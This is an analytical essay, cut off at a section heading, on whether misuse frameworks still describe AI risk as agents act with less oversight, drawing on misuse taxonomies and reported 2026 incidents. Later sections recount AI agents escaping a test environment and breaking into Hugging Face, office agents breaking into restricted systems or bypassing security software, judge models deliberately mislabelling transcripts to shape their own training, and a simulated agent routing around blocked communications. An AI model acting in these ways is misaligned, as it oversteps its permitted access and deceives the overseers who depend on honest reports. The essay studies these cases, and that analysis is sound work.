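# Does the human-actor model of misuse still describe AI risk when AI systems act with less human oversight?

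## What the human-actor model of misuse says and assumes

In the human-actor model, AI misuse is harm that a person intends and uses an AI system as a tool to cause. Security researchers, AI companies and governments have worked with some version of this model since at least 2018, mostly without naming it, and it underlies familiar safeguards such as training chatbots to refuse harmful requests. The model took shape when AI systems mostly gave an output to a person, who then decided what to do with it. Companies now also deploy systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and it is an open question how much of the model still applies to them.

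Suppose a fraudster wants money from the staff of a mid-sized firm. He asks a chatbot to write a message that appears to come from the payroll office and asks the reader to confirm a bank password. He emails it to two hundred addresses. One employee types in her password, and he empties her account. (Security specialists call this phishing, or spear phishing when the attacker tailors the message to a particular target.) The chain runs from a person to a tool to an act to a victim. The chatbot only writes the message, and the fraudster takes every action that reaches the victim.

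Anyone who tells the story this way takes five things for granted:

- Aim: a person holds the harmful aim. The fraudster wanted the money before he opened the chatbot.
- Choice: a person picks the target and the means. He settled on this firm, on payroll as the pretext, and on email over the telephone.
- Uplift: the AI only adds capability. Uplift is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of succeeding at a harmful task. Without the chatbot he would have written a clumsier message, and clumsy messages sometimes work too.
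- Leverage: stopping the person stops the harm. If the police arrest him on Monday, no emails go out on Tuesday.
- Attribution: investigators can trace the harm to that person. The receiving bank account, the email records and the chatbot provider's logs all lead back to him, at least in principle.

These assumptions can fail separately. A fraudster who covers his tracks well prevents attribution, but he still had the aim and made the choices. Leverage partly depends on attribution, since the police cannot arrest someone they cannot find. However, a chatbot provider can cut off an abusive account without learning who owns it.

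### Where the picture comes from

The assumption that someone aims to do harm entered the literature as a decision about scope. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) based the founding survey of AI misuse, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on the findings of an Oxford workshop on AI and security. They considered only cases in which a person or organisation uses AI, or compromises an AI system, "with an aim to undermine the security of another individual, organisation or collective". They left for others to study the threats that arise between parties who mean no harm, such as competing groups cutting corners on safety, or conflicts that escalate because autonomous weapons act too fast, though they called these threats real and urgent. The survey therefore never claimed that every AI harm has an ill-intentioned person behind it.

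Spear phishing was one of Brundage and colleagues' main examples. It works better than generic phishing but takes more work, because someone has to find a valuable target, research that person's contacts and write a plausible message. Attackers therefore trade scale against effectiveness. Brundage and colleagues argued that automating the research and writing would reduce this trade-off. More people could carry out such attacks, existing attackers could do so more often, and minor targets would become worth the effort. For example, an attacker might no longer need to speak the victim's language. They also expected AI to make some people more willing to attack, by giving them anonymity and distance from the victim.

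Some of their other examples do not fit the model's assumptions well. They expected attacks to become harder to attribute, and in one fictional scenario an assassin hides a bomb in an office cleaning robot that investigators can trace only to a cash sale in a shop. They also pointed out that no team of people could choose the flight path of every drone in a swarm, and that malware on a computer cut off from all networks cannot receive orders. In these cases a human chooses the target and the general method, and the machine determines the details. If the assumption about human choice meant that a person decides every step, it was false before anyone built a modern AI agent. It is defensible in the weaker form that a person makes the choices that matter.

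A year later Allan Dafoe, one of the 2018 authors, co-wrote a short critique of how analysts at the time mostly divided AI risks. They sorted them into misuse, where people use AI unethically, and accidents, where AI systems behave in ways nobody intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm and to a single person whose changed behaviour would have made the harm much less likely. For misuse that person is the malicious user, and the remedy is to change his motives, incentives or access. For accidents it is an engineer who should have been more careful or more competent. Both categories therefore rely on the leverage assumption, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe doubted that it holds in general.

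They proposed adding a structural perspective. Structural risk is harm that comes from how systems, people and incentives fit together, without anyone intending it or any single part failing. Their example was the European railway system of 1914. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, but their interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation. On one prominent interpretation, this helped bring on a war that many of those governments entered defensively.

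Zwetsloot and Dafoe also discussed the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the braking off because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. One can call the crash structural because of that pressure, or an accident, or negligence by identifiable people. The same difficulty came up in an online discussion titled *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). One view there was that negligent but unintended harm falls between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people readily blame a company for an accident, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX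 crashes, whereas calling a harm "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. On that usage, the Uber crash is only partly structural.

### How two current schemes divide the risk

Shah later led a much longer treatment at Google DeepMind, with Dafoe again among the authors. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to mean a system at least as good as the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sort risks by which party, if any, has bad intent, and arrive at four areas:

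- In misuse, the user instructs the AI system to cause harm, against the intent of the developer (the organisation that builds the model). The user is the adversary.
- In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. Here the AI is the adversary.
- In a mistake, the system causes harm without knowing it would, like an agent running a power grid that overloads a line because nobody told it the line needed repair.
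- Structural risks come from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, where correcting any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" in a sense that does not require the system to be conscious or able to put its reasons into words. They ask whether the reason for the harmful output lies in the system or its training, where one could in principle find it, or in facts the system never received. If a system jokes about death and upsets a user who is at a funeral, which the system had no way to know, the joke is a mistake. An assistant that praises weak arguments because training rewarded flattery is misaligned, even though it isn't plotting anything. Shah and colleagues define misalignment relative to the developer's intent. A slightly wider definition also includes the intent of the user, meaning whoever gives the system its task.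 Under that definition, misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims, or choosing means, that its developer and user did not want.

Shah and colleagues sort risks by intent because the countermeasures differ. Against misuse, they want to keep bad actors away from dangerous capabilities. The developer trains the model to refuse, monitors how people use it, restricts some functions to vetted users and protects the model from theft. Against misalignment, the developer tries to train a system with acceptable goals and, in case that fails, treats it as an untrusted insider and limits what it can access. Shah and colleagues set aside mistakes, because ordinary safety engineering should make severe harm from them unlikely, and structural risks, because these often need new norms or institutions that no developer can supply alone.

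They say that the four areas can overlap and do not cover every risk. Their example of overlap is a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the developer's control. The phishing case is arguably another. If the developer trained the chatbot to refuse such requests and it complied anyway, the fraudster committed misuse and the chatbot produced harmful output for reasons its developer would not endorse. Their definition of misuse requires acting against the developer's intent, so it excludes a developer that builds a system to do harm. The 2018 definition covered any individual or organisation, including such a developer.

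Reducing the risk of misalignment can increase the risk of misuse, because an AI system that faithfully does what its user wants is more useful to a user with bad aims. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that both risks could be catastrophic, and that many current techniques for making AI systems do what people want plausibly increase the danger of misuse. They think approaches without this side effect are possible in principle. The human-actor model describes the misuse side of this trade-off, where the system does what its user wants and the harm comes from the user's aims.

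The second scheme has more official standing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, and on evidence published before December 2025. It divides risks into three categories. Malicious use covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable performance and loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's effective control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Systemic risks follow from the wide deployment of AI across society, and the report discusses two at length, effects on jobs and effects on people's ability to make their own decisions.

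| What drives the harm | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Shah and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person means it | Misuse | Misuse | Malicious use |
| The AI system pursues something unwanted | Accident | Misalignment | Malfunction (loss of control, in severe cases) |
| The AI system errs | Accident | Mistake | Malfunction (reliability) |
| Several AI systems interact badly | Structure | Structural risk | Malfunction (reliability) |
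| Wide adoption changes society | Structure | Structural risk | Systemic risk |

The top row hardly varies, and that row is the human-actor model. The others do vary. Where Shah and colleagues write of the AI as an adversary, Bengio and colleagues file the same concern under malfunctions, in the same chapter as invented legal citations. An adversary has aims that a defender can try to anticipate, and a malfunction is something an engineer repairs. In security work the threat actor is the party whose aims and choices drive an attack, so a reader who starts from one scheme will find it natural to ask whether an AI system could be a threat actor, and a reader who starts from the other may find the question odd. (The international authors do say that loss of control becomes more likely if systems have goals that conflict with people's intentions, so the difference is more one of filing than of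 substance.)

### The model as a formula

Brundage and colleagues described in words how AI could raise the harm from malicious use: more people able to attack, greater willingness to do so, more effective attacks. One can write the human-actor model as a product:

Added harm = N × p × (s₁ − s₀) × L

N is the number of ill-intentioned people, p is the chance that each tries in a given year, s₁ is the success rate with AI, s₀ is the success rate without it, and L is the loss per success. The term in brackets is the uplift.

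Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people are inclined to commit payroll fraud and each has a 20 per cent chance of trying it this year, which makes 2,000 attempts. Without AI, 2 per cent of attempts succeed, and with AI 5 per cent do, so AI raises the number of successes from 40 to 100. If each success costs the victim 5,000 dollars, the AI has added 60 × 5,000 = 300,000 dollars of harm. This figure excludes the 40 thefts that would have happened anyway.

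Most of the model's assumptions are visible in its terms. N counts people with a harmful aim, and p stands for their choice to act on it. In the bracket, the AI adds to what a person could already do. Leverage follows from the multiplication, since reducing either N or p to zero makes the whole product zero. Attribution has no term of its own but affects p, because people who expect investigators to find them are less likely to try.

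The product form also explains why an analyst can worry about both payroll fraud and biological weapons. Fraud has a large N and a modest L. A biological attack has a tiny N and p, but its L is so large that a small change in the bracket matters a lot.

The formula is cruder than the reasoning it summarises, because it assumes that AI changes neither N nor p. Suppose the anonymity that AI offers raises each person's chance of trying from 20 to 30 per cent. Attempts rise from 2,000 to 3,000 and successes from 40 to 150, so the added harm is 110 × 5,000 = 550,000 dollars. Putting the new p into the formula gives only 450,000 dollars, because the formula counts only the improvement in the success rate for the 1,000 extra attempts. Those attempts would not have happened without AI, so all of their successes are added harm. Repeat attempts cause a similar problem. If each fraudster can now run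 ten campaigns a year, p has to become an expected number of attempts, which can exceed one. Subtracting total harm without AI from total harm with AI avoids both problems.

Measured values for the terms are scarce. Bengio and colleagues report that incidents involving AI-generated content are rising, but that systematic data on how often AI-enabled crime happens and how much damage it does remain limited. The bracketed term is easier to study because researchers can give one group an AI system and compare its results with those of a group without it. For weapons development, Bengio and colleagues say that controlled studies and new benchmarks suggest AI helps substantially more than the internet alone. They add that larger studies are needed to confirm this and that experts still disagree about whether novices or skilled people gain most.

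The formula gives zero when N, the number of ill-intentioned people, is zero, however accurately the terms are measured. It therefore leaves out any harm that occurs without such people. A matching formula for AI agents would have to count runs of the agent, regardless of who started them.

### AI agents and three degrees of oversight

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses its own steps toward a goal someone has given it, using tools such as a web browser, a program for running code or account credentials. A system that looks up a firm's staff, writes to each of them, reads the replies and decides whom to press further is an agent in this sense, but a chatbot that only writes a phishing email is not. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the deployment of agents increased sharply during 2025 while their autonomy also rose, with further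 growth in early 2026. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, see this as a break with the assumption, built into much regulation, that human users necessarily stand between an AI system and its effects on the world.

How far AI risk departs from the human-actor model depends on human oversight, meaning people's ability to see, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does. The fraudster can illustrate three degrees of oversight if he now uses an agent instead of a chatbot.

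Suppose first that he approves each step. The agent proposes a target and he agrees; it drafts a message and he reads it and clicks "send". This is close to the original case, and all five assumptions seem to hold about as well as they did there, though the one about choice is slightly more doubtful. After the fiftieth proposal he may be clicking without reading, and approving something without thinking about it is a choice only in a weak sense. Bengio and colleagues use the term "automation bias" for the general tendency to trust what an AI system produces without enough scrutiny.

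Suppose next that the agent works through the staff list by itself while the fraudster watches and can interrupt. The agent now picks the individual targets and the wording, and he only has to let it continue. This puts choice in serious doubt, at least over the means. It also puts leverage in doubt, because an interruption only helps if it comes in time. Bengio and colleagues similarly regard failures by agents as more dangerous than failures by chatbots because people have fewer chances to step in before the damage. If the police take the fraudster away from his screen, they also remove the only person who could have stopped the agent.

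In the last version he sets only the goal, which is to get money out of this firm, and leaves the agent to work alone. This puts four of the assumptions in doubt. The agent may have chosen the victims and the method, perhaps one he has never heard of. Uplift becomes hard to define, because someone who contributes only a goal may have had no chance of success without the AI, in which case s₁ − s₀ measures what the agent can do more than what it adds to him. Leverage weakens further, because the agent can keep working after his arrest for as long as its credentials and computing power last. Attribution depends on whether anyone kept a record linking the agent's acts to the person who started it. The developer and the deployer (whoever put the agent into service) also shaped what it did.

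In all three versions, the fraudster wants the money however little he supervises the AI, so reducing oversight does not by itself remove the ill-intentioned person. A case without such a person has to start with an ordinary goal. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how the AI company Anthropic asked its model Claude to run a small office vending machine at a profit. Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost. A later version of the system, installed at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than 1,000 dollars, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Nobody at Anthropic had wanted any of this, though the employees who talked the agent into discounts had aims of their own.

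The sums were trivial, but the person who set the goal neither wanted nor foresaw the step the agent took. It was an early, harmless case of something similar to what security specialists now worry about, the unsanctioned action, which is an act by an AI agent that no one with authority over it asked for or permitted. Such cases cast doubt even on the assumption about aim, and they are no longer confined to vending machines. Agents have now broken into the computer systems of real organisations without human supervision, as PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) reports.

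## The view that a person is still behind every AI harm

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many commentators blamed people. Will Douglas Heaven, the senior AI editor of MIT Technology Review, called it a case of "human hubris, not rogue AI". The security company Recorded Future published *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. On this view, a person is still behind the harm, but that person may be a careless engineer instead of a fraudster.

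People who hold the view use three arguments:

- Minds: AI systems have no intentions, so it makes no sense to speak of an AI attacker.
- Causes: people supply an agent's goal, tools, credentials and limits, so every harmful act traces back to a human decision.
- Blame: saying "the AI did it" lets companies escape responsibility.

People who hold this view often combine three claims. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, made all three within a few sentences in AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*. She said that basic engineering practices could have prevented the incident, that the models have no autonomy or intent, and that pretending otherwise conveniently lets OpenAI absolve itself. Any one of these claims could be true while the other two are false.

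### A tool that people can keep under control

The most developed statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Writing before the incidents, they use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades and through firms and institutions that had time to adapt. They describe AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of" and reject the idea that AI is itself an agent in determining its future.

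They want people to control AI systems by auditing them before deployment, monitoring them afterwards, giving them only the access they need, and building in automatic stops. They don't require a person to approve each step, because they expect such approval either to become a rubber stamp or to make products lose out to faster, less safe ones. They also expect commercial pressure to help, since a poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth running.

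Narayanan and Kapoor's example of misuse is a phishing campaign much like the payroll fraud described earlier. They point out that none of the steps the attacker asks the model to carry out has to look malicious. The harm comes from how the attacker combines the steps, and that plan is in his own software, which the model has no access to. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that training models to refuse will never be the main defence, and that email filters, browser protections and staff training matter more.

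This is a good reason to locate the harmful aim in the person, because it depends on what information the model has, not on whether the model has a mind. However, it assumes that the attacker combines the steps himself. If he gives an agent only the goal, the agent puts the steps together, so the plan is no longer hidden from it. The practical advice holds up better than the reasoning behind it, because the aim is still his and an email filter works no matter who planned the campaign.

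Many people also have harmful aims. According to Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026), hackers and state-backed groups have so far benefited most from agents in cybersecurity. In one campaign that Anthropic described in 2025, AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work while people selected the targets.

### How guests on one podcast argue for it

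In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied how people reason about AI risk in long conversations. They first posted the study in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026. They used 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview series whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. The episodes were released between April 2018 and March 2026.

They first used language models to summarise what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects. Two models then separately broke each summary into conclusions and supporting premises, and a third compared the two versions and produced a final one. Each premise got one of five labels: current fact, forecast, claim about cause and effect, definition, or value judgement. The models also added unstated premises that the conclusions needed, and about three quarters of the conclusions had at least one. This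 produced 1,943 conclusions, each typically supported by four to seven premises.

To find out why people disagree about existential risk, Koçak and colleagues had the models compare 9,182 pairs of conclusions from different speakers, one optimistic and one pessimistic, and identify the premises that clashed. Causal claims and forecasts together made up about two thirds of the clashes. Claims about current facts made up 19 per cent, although they were about 39 per cent of the premises. The speakers mostly disagreed about how AI works and what it will do, and evidence can in principle change minds about both.

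The models also grouped arguments that relied on the same mechanism, and the researchers sorted the groups by the question each addressed. One question was whether the risk is human misuse or autonomous AI agency, and eight speakers argued that it is human misuse. Broadly, they reasoned that AI systems have no independent will and are tools that people direct, so the harms come from human decisions that AI enables or amplifies, and any danger to civilisation must originate with people. Only one optimistic argument about existential risk had more support. Ten speakers argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence.

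The first step of that reasoning merges an argument about causes ("tools that people direct") with one about minds ("no independent will"). Among the pessimists under the same heading, seven speakers feared that a few organisations or states would use powerful AI to control whole populations, and three feared that AI would help people who want to cause mass harm. So both sides expected misuse, but they disagreed about whether it replaces the danger from autonomous systems or adds to it. Evidence that people misuse AI can't settle that disagreement.

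The counts cover arguments made by one host's guests, in interviews that all came out before the July break-in. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. This suggests that the extraction was mostly accurate, but the students checked the arguments against summaries that the models had also written.

### The argument about minds

In ordinary speech, an attacker is someone who wants something, so if AI systems want nothing, calling one an attacker is a category mistake.

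This argument became prominent after the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote about OpenAI's agents as "civilizations" that rose and fell. The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) objected to his speculation about the frustration the agents "felt". Gizmodo's *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* reports that the economist Christian Catalini told people to "stop anthropomorphizing" because, he said, it directs attention to the wrong problem. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, wanted an account closer to the dry report that follows a plane crash.

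Even if AI systems have no intentions at all, someone playing chess against a program still does well to assume that it will take an undefended queen. People who defend computer networks are in a similar position. Il Foglio describes a session, observed by Unit 42 security researchers, in which a model tried to exploit a vulnerability, failed, rated the target as low-value and looked for a better one. No human had asked it to change targets. A defender who considered only the operator's request would probably not have predicted the switch, but one who considered what would advance the goal might have.

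Goedecke goes further in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, claiming that treating AI systems as human-like is a much better way to predict what they do. He argues that they tend to act in human-like ways because developers train them on human text and then deliberately give them a personality. This seems plausible for some behaviour, but it doesn't justify every human-sounding description. For example, Patel wrote that agents were "giddy with excitement", but that description probably wouldn't help a defender predict anything he couldn't already predict from the agents' goal.

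Richard Werner, a consultant at the security company Trend Micro, writes in TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch* that such agents are not malicious by design. He calls them goal-pursuing systems and says the trouble arises when they pursue an objective in a way a person would not want. One can use this description without taking a position on whether the agents have minds.

Defenders of the view can reply that this concedes their point. Engineers say that a thermostat "tries" to keep a room warm, and nobody infers that a thermostat could be a criminal. That reply seems right about guilt, but it gives little support to the human-actor model, whose first assumption is that a *person* holds the harmful aim. When an agent does harm that no person wanted, showing that the AI had no intentions doesn't show that a person intended the harm.

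### The argument about causes

The title of Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* is a quote from Loris Degioanni, the founder of the security company Sysdig. People give an agent its task, tools and credentials, and they set the limits of its autonomy. Degioanni thinks much of what looks like autonomy is an agent filling in gaps that people left in their instructions. OpenAI's account of its own test environments fits this view because its staff decided which tasks ran without internet access and which agents could delegate work to others.

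The argument is useful for finding remedies. For example, an agent that reads public statistics can do less damage when something goes wrong if it has no credentials for anything else.

But Degioanni also says that "agents ultimately decide how they'll get there", and in these incidents the harm came from how they got there. The agents reached Hugging Face "without the knowledge or approval of any human", according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026). People caused the break-in in the sense that it would not have happened without their decisions, but it doesn't follow that any of them chose it.

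If a firm hires a bookkeeper, gives her a task, a password and a spending limit, and she steals from a client, the firm has supplied everything on Degioanni's list, but nobody would say it chose the theft. Someone who believes a person is behind every AI harm will answer that the bookkeeper has a mind of her own and the agent doesn't. That may be true, but then the argument about causes depends on the argument about minds, which showed at most that the agent didn't choose the harm in the way a person would.

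The length of the task also matters. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), Daniel Alabi, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, says that OpenAI relied on a judgement made at the start of the test, although a long-running task can create new risks as it proceeds. He wants a fresh assessment each time something changes. Alabi is criticising a human decision, which supports the argument about causes. But his criticism also implies that the original decision covers less and less of what the agent does later.

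Narayanan and Kapoor imagined a robot that is told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and so ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. They predicted that such behaviour would lead to immediate shutdown and redesign, long before anyone trusted the system with important decisions. They also expected that agents trained to maximise a single objective over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended settings.

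The events of 2026 fit the first part of this prediction fairly well. OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own tests found that the model did not reliably stay within the scope of its tasks. But the prediction assumes that a system can fail its early tests without hurting outsiders. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also in a test, and their failure hurt an outsider. The agents were not ineffective, either. The essay was mainly concerned with catastrophic harm, however, and none occurred, so its larger claim remains untested.

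A paper the two published with Stephan Rabanser in February 2026 may fit the incidents better. They proposed that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). An agent can be very good at reaching a goal but undependable in how it does so, and researchers can study this without deciding whether the agent has intentions.

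The practical value of the argument about causes depends on whether better human decisions would be enough to prevent harm. Khlaaf says that standard practices could have prevented the July incident entirely. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that, according to researchers, better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Both could be right, since Khlaaf was talking about one past event and the researchers about future ones. If the researchers are right, people will still have made all the decisions that led to the harm, but deciding not to run the agent may be the only sure way to prevent it.

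### The argument about blame

A company that says its agents escaped makes itself sound unlucky and its product sound powerful. A commentary in Lawfare noted that OpenAI's disclosure described models so capable that they got out in pursuit of a goal, rather than negligence or a badly configured test environment. It concluded, "The apology doubles as an advertisement." A critic quoted in The National (2026) had expected someone to go to prison, and complained that the press was discussing "rogue" models instead of what OpenAI had done.

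This is a fair complaint about how companies talk, but it doesn't refute the claim that the AI acted on its own, because that claim can be convenient for a company and still be accurate. Critics can have motives too. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued that few people were accepting what the incident implied, and its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor.

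Who is responsible for a harm is a separate question from who acted. Werner gives the example of a bank whose fraud-detection algorithm accidentally freezes every customer's account overnight. The algorithm froze the accounts, but the bank is clearly responsible. He accepts that "the AI acted on its own" is technically true of the July attack but calls it irrelevant to responsibility. He even describes the agent as something close to "a persistent, adaptive actor that happened not to be a person". So one can accept his argument about responsibility and still reject the rest of the view.

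Lawyers seem to find the separation natural. Joanna Smykowski, a New York attorney, told Live Science that she doesn't think a company can avoid responsibility by saying that the AI acted on its own. The critics' concern is therefore more political than logical. If the public comes to see such incidents as like bad weather, governments may put less pressure on the companies. The pressure could also increase, since a company that admits it cannot contain its own product gives regulators a reason to step in. Lawfare expected more scrutiny of OpenAI however the company described what happened.

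### Widening misuse to cover reckless deployment

Holders of this view can best reply that careless deployment is itself a human act. Werner counts three accountable decisions in the July case: the organisation built a system capable of autonomous action, tested it with reduced constraints, and failed to contain it, though the last is arguably more an omission than a decision. The human-actor model could be widened to include such acts by defining misuse as harm that a person intends or recklessly risks by building, deploying or using an AI system. A person is reckless if they know of a serious risk and take it without good reason.

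An advantage of the proposal is that it directs attention to the party that can change something. It also becomes easier to apply over time, because after July 2026 no developer can plausibly claim it didn't know an agent might leave a test.

This view has to drop the assumption about aim, because a reckless deployer doesn't want the harm and would usually give something up to avoid it. It also has to drop uplift, since he wasn't attempting a harmful task that AI could make more likely to succeed. The assumption about choice holds only in that he chose the conditions under which the agent picked its own target. Leverage is limited to prevention, because making him more careful beforehand reduces the harm, but arresting him while the agent runs may achieve nothing. Attribution still works reasonably well as long as the agent runs on a known company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did.

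The arithmetic changes accordingly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that deployers start a million agent runs a year, a tenth of them recklessly. A careful run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending in a harmful act, a reckless run has a 1 in 10,000 chance, and each harmful act costs 50,000 dollars. The 100,000 reckless runs produce ten harmful acts, one of which would have happened even with proper care. Recklessness therefore adds nine harmful acts, or 450,000 dollars of harm:

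Added harm = R × (q₁ − q₀) × L

Here R is the number of reckless runs, q₁ is the chance of a harmful act without proper care, q₀ is the chance with it, and L is the loss per act. The formula resembles the earlier one for misuse, with carelessness replacing uplift. But it has no term for people with bad intentions, so persuading, deterring or locking up all of them would not change the result.

Narayanan and Kapoor use "misuse" more narrowly, for cases with an ill-intentioned user. They define misalignment partly by the absence of such a user, and they hold developers and deployers primarily responsible for accidents. This seems tidier, since it keeps the emphasis on human responsibility but separates a fraudster from a careless laboratory. The measures that stop one do little about the other.

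The widened definition also leaves out the nine harmful acts that the 900,000 careful runs produce in the example, since no one behind those runs was malicious or reckless. A defender of the view could say that running such agents at all is reckless. Every case would then fit the model, but only because any harm that followed any human decision would count as misuse, and no incident could disprove the model.

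## The view that an AI agent can itself be the threat actor

People who think an AI agent can be a threat actor look for the choice a defender would have had to predict in order to prevent a harm, and they argue that the agent sometimes made that choice. They don't dispute that a determined investigator can find a human decision behind any harm an agent does.

Suppose an accountant asks an agent to reconcile a year of supplier invoices by Friday. One folder is locked. The agent could report this, ask for access or leave the folder out. Instead, it finds a colleague's password in an old file and uses it. The accountant wanted the invoices reconciled and hadn't considered that the agent might use someone's password to do it.

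The argument from cases like this has five steps:

1. People give an agent a goal and let it work out how to get there.
2. For many goals, some of the useful steps are harmful, such as using someone else's password.
3. Agents sometimes take a harmful step that no person picked or foresaw.
4. To predict that step, a defender has to know how the agent selects its steps. Knowing what the person wanted isn't enough.
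5. In these cases the agent's aims and choices drive the attack, which makes it the threat actor.

Most of the dispute is about whether agents do this (step 3) and whether the label fits them (step 5). The label looks only half right for the accountant's agent, which chose the means but got its aim from her. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes dozens of real breaches in much the same way, with people setting the objective and agents improvising the means. If agents do no more than that, the human-actor model's assumption about choice fails, but its assumption about aim may still hold. A bolder claim is that agents sometimes also pursue aims that nobody gave them.

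### Intent without a mind

In this argument, an agent intends an outcome if its behaviour is organised around that outcome and adapts when something blocks the way. Researchers can test for intent in this sense by changing only the outcome and seeing whether the behaviour changes, or by blocking one route and seeing whether the agent looks for another. Neither test involves consciousness, nor does Shah and colleagues' definition of "knowingly".

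A thermostat fails the second test because it doesn't try another way to heat the house if the boiler breaks. A chess program passes both tests, but only within the game. An AI agent is a more plausible threat actor because it can send emails and log in to other people's computers.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that comes close to the first test. AI companies use models as judges to grade the behaviour of other models, and the grades can influence later training. The researchers gave judges 18 transcripts in which a model had refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds, for example because they involved helping with mass surveillance. The judge had to say whether the model had followed the instructions, and the right answer was always "non-compliant". The researchers also told the judges in the prompt that the developer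 would use non-compliant transcripts to train such behaviour out of future models.

Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4 per cent of 90 calls. When the researchers changed the prompt so that training would penalise the compliant transcripts instead, the rate fell to 3.3 per cent. The transcripts and the right answer were the same in both conditions. For another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, the rate fell from 85.6 to 16.7 per cent. The labels therefore depended on what they would cause, which counts as intent under the thin account.

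The operator had asked only for accurate labels, so this is also evidence for the bolder claim about aims. Anthropic had presumably trained the underlying values into its models, but nobody had asked the models to act on those values by mislabelling data. The judges could also have declined, and when Lynch and colleagues made that an explicit option, the Claude judges mostly took it. Even then, several returned a wrong label in between 4 and 27 per cent of calls. In the original set-up, four models from other developers mislabelled far less than the Claude judges did, at 1 to 14 per cent. But the researchers chose transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to care about, so this doesn't show that the other models are more honest in general.

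There is also some evidence that agents try another method when one is blocked. In another simulation by the same group, an agent at a fictional AI company believed that the company was misreporting a safety result. After the company's systems blocked the agent's messages to outsiders, the agent helped a hesitant employee raise the matter outside. None of the simulated colleagues had suggested this, because the researchers had instructed the model playing them not to. This was one selected transcript, though, and no model sent confidential material out of the company itself in more than 3 of 20 runs.

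### Harmful means to an ordinary end

Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, published in March 2026, describes experiments that closely resemble the accountant's story. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of AI models, built a fictional firm with a working computer network. It gave agents based on commercially available models three office jobs: researching documents, backing up files and writing social media posts. The agents' standing instructions did not mention hacking or security.

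In the research job, a user asked when the chief executive would step down. The answer was in a document that the agents had no permission to open. One agent reported this to the agent managing it, which kept demanding results. In some runs, the first agent eventually broke into the document system and fetched the answer, although nobody had asked it to break in.

The other two jobs give weaker support, because a malicious user made the request. He asked the backup agent to save a file that was really malware. He asked the social media agents for a post containing a password, and falsely claimed that management had approved it. In some runs the agents bypassed security software, though he had not told them to. These cases depart from the human-actor model because the agents chose part of the means, but the harmful aim was still the user's. Irregular claims in its online summary that the tests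 involved no adversarial prompting, which is hard to reconcile with a user who lies about having permission.

Irregular uses "attack vector" for an agent that an attacker hijacks and "agentic threat actor" for an agent that takes offensive action without direction from its designers or an attacker. Only the research job clearly fits the second term. Irregular did not name the models or publish rates, though the agents refused in most runs of the password task. Its tests therefore show that agents can take such action during office work but give little idea of how often they do.

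### Aims that nobody assigned

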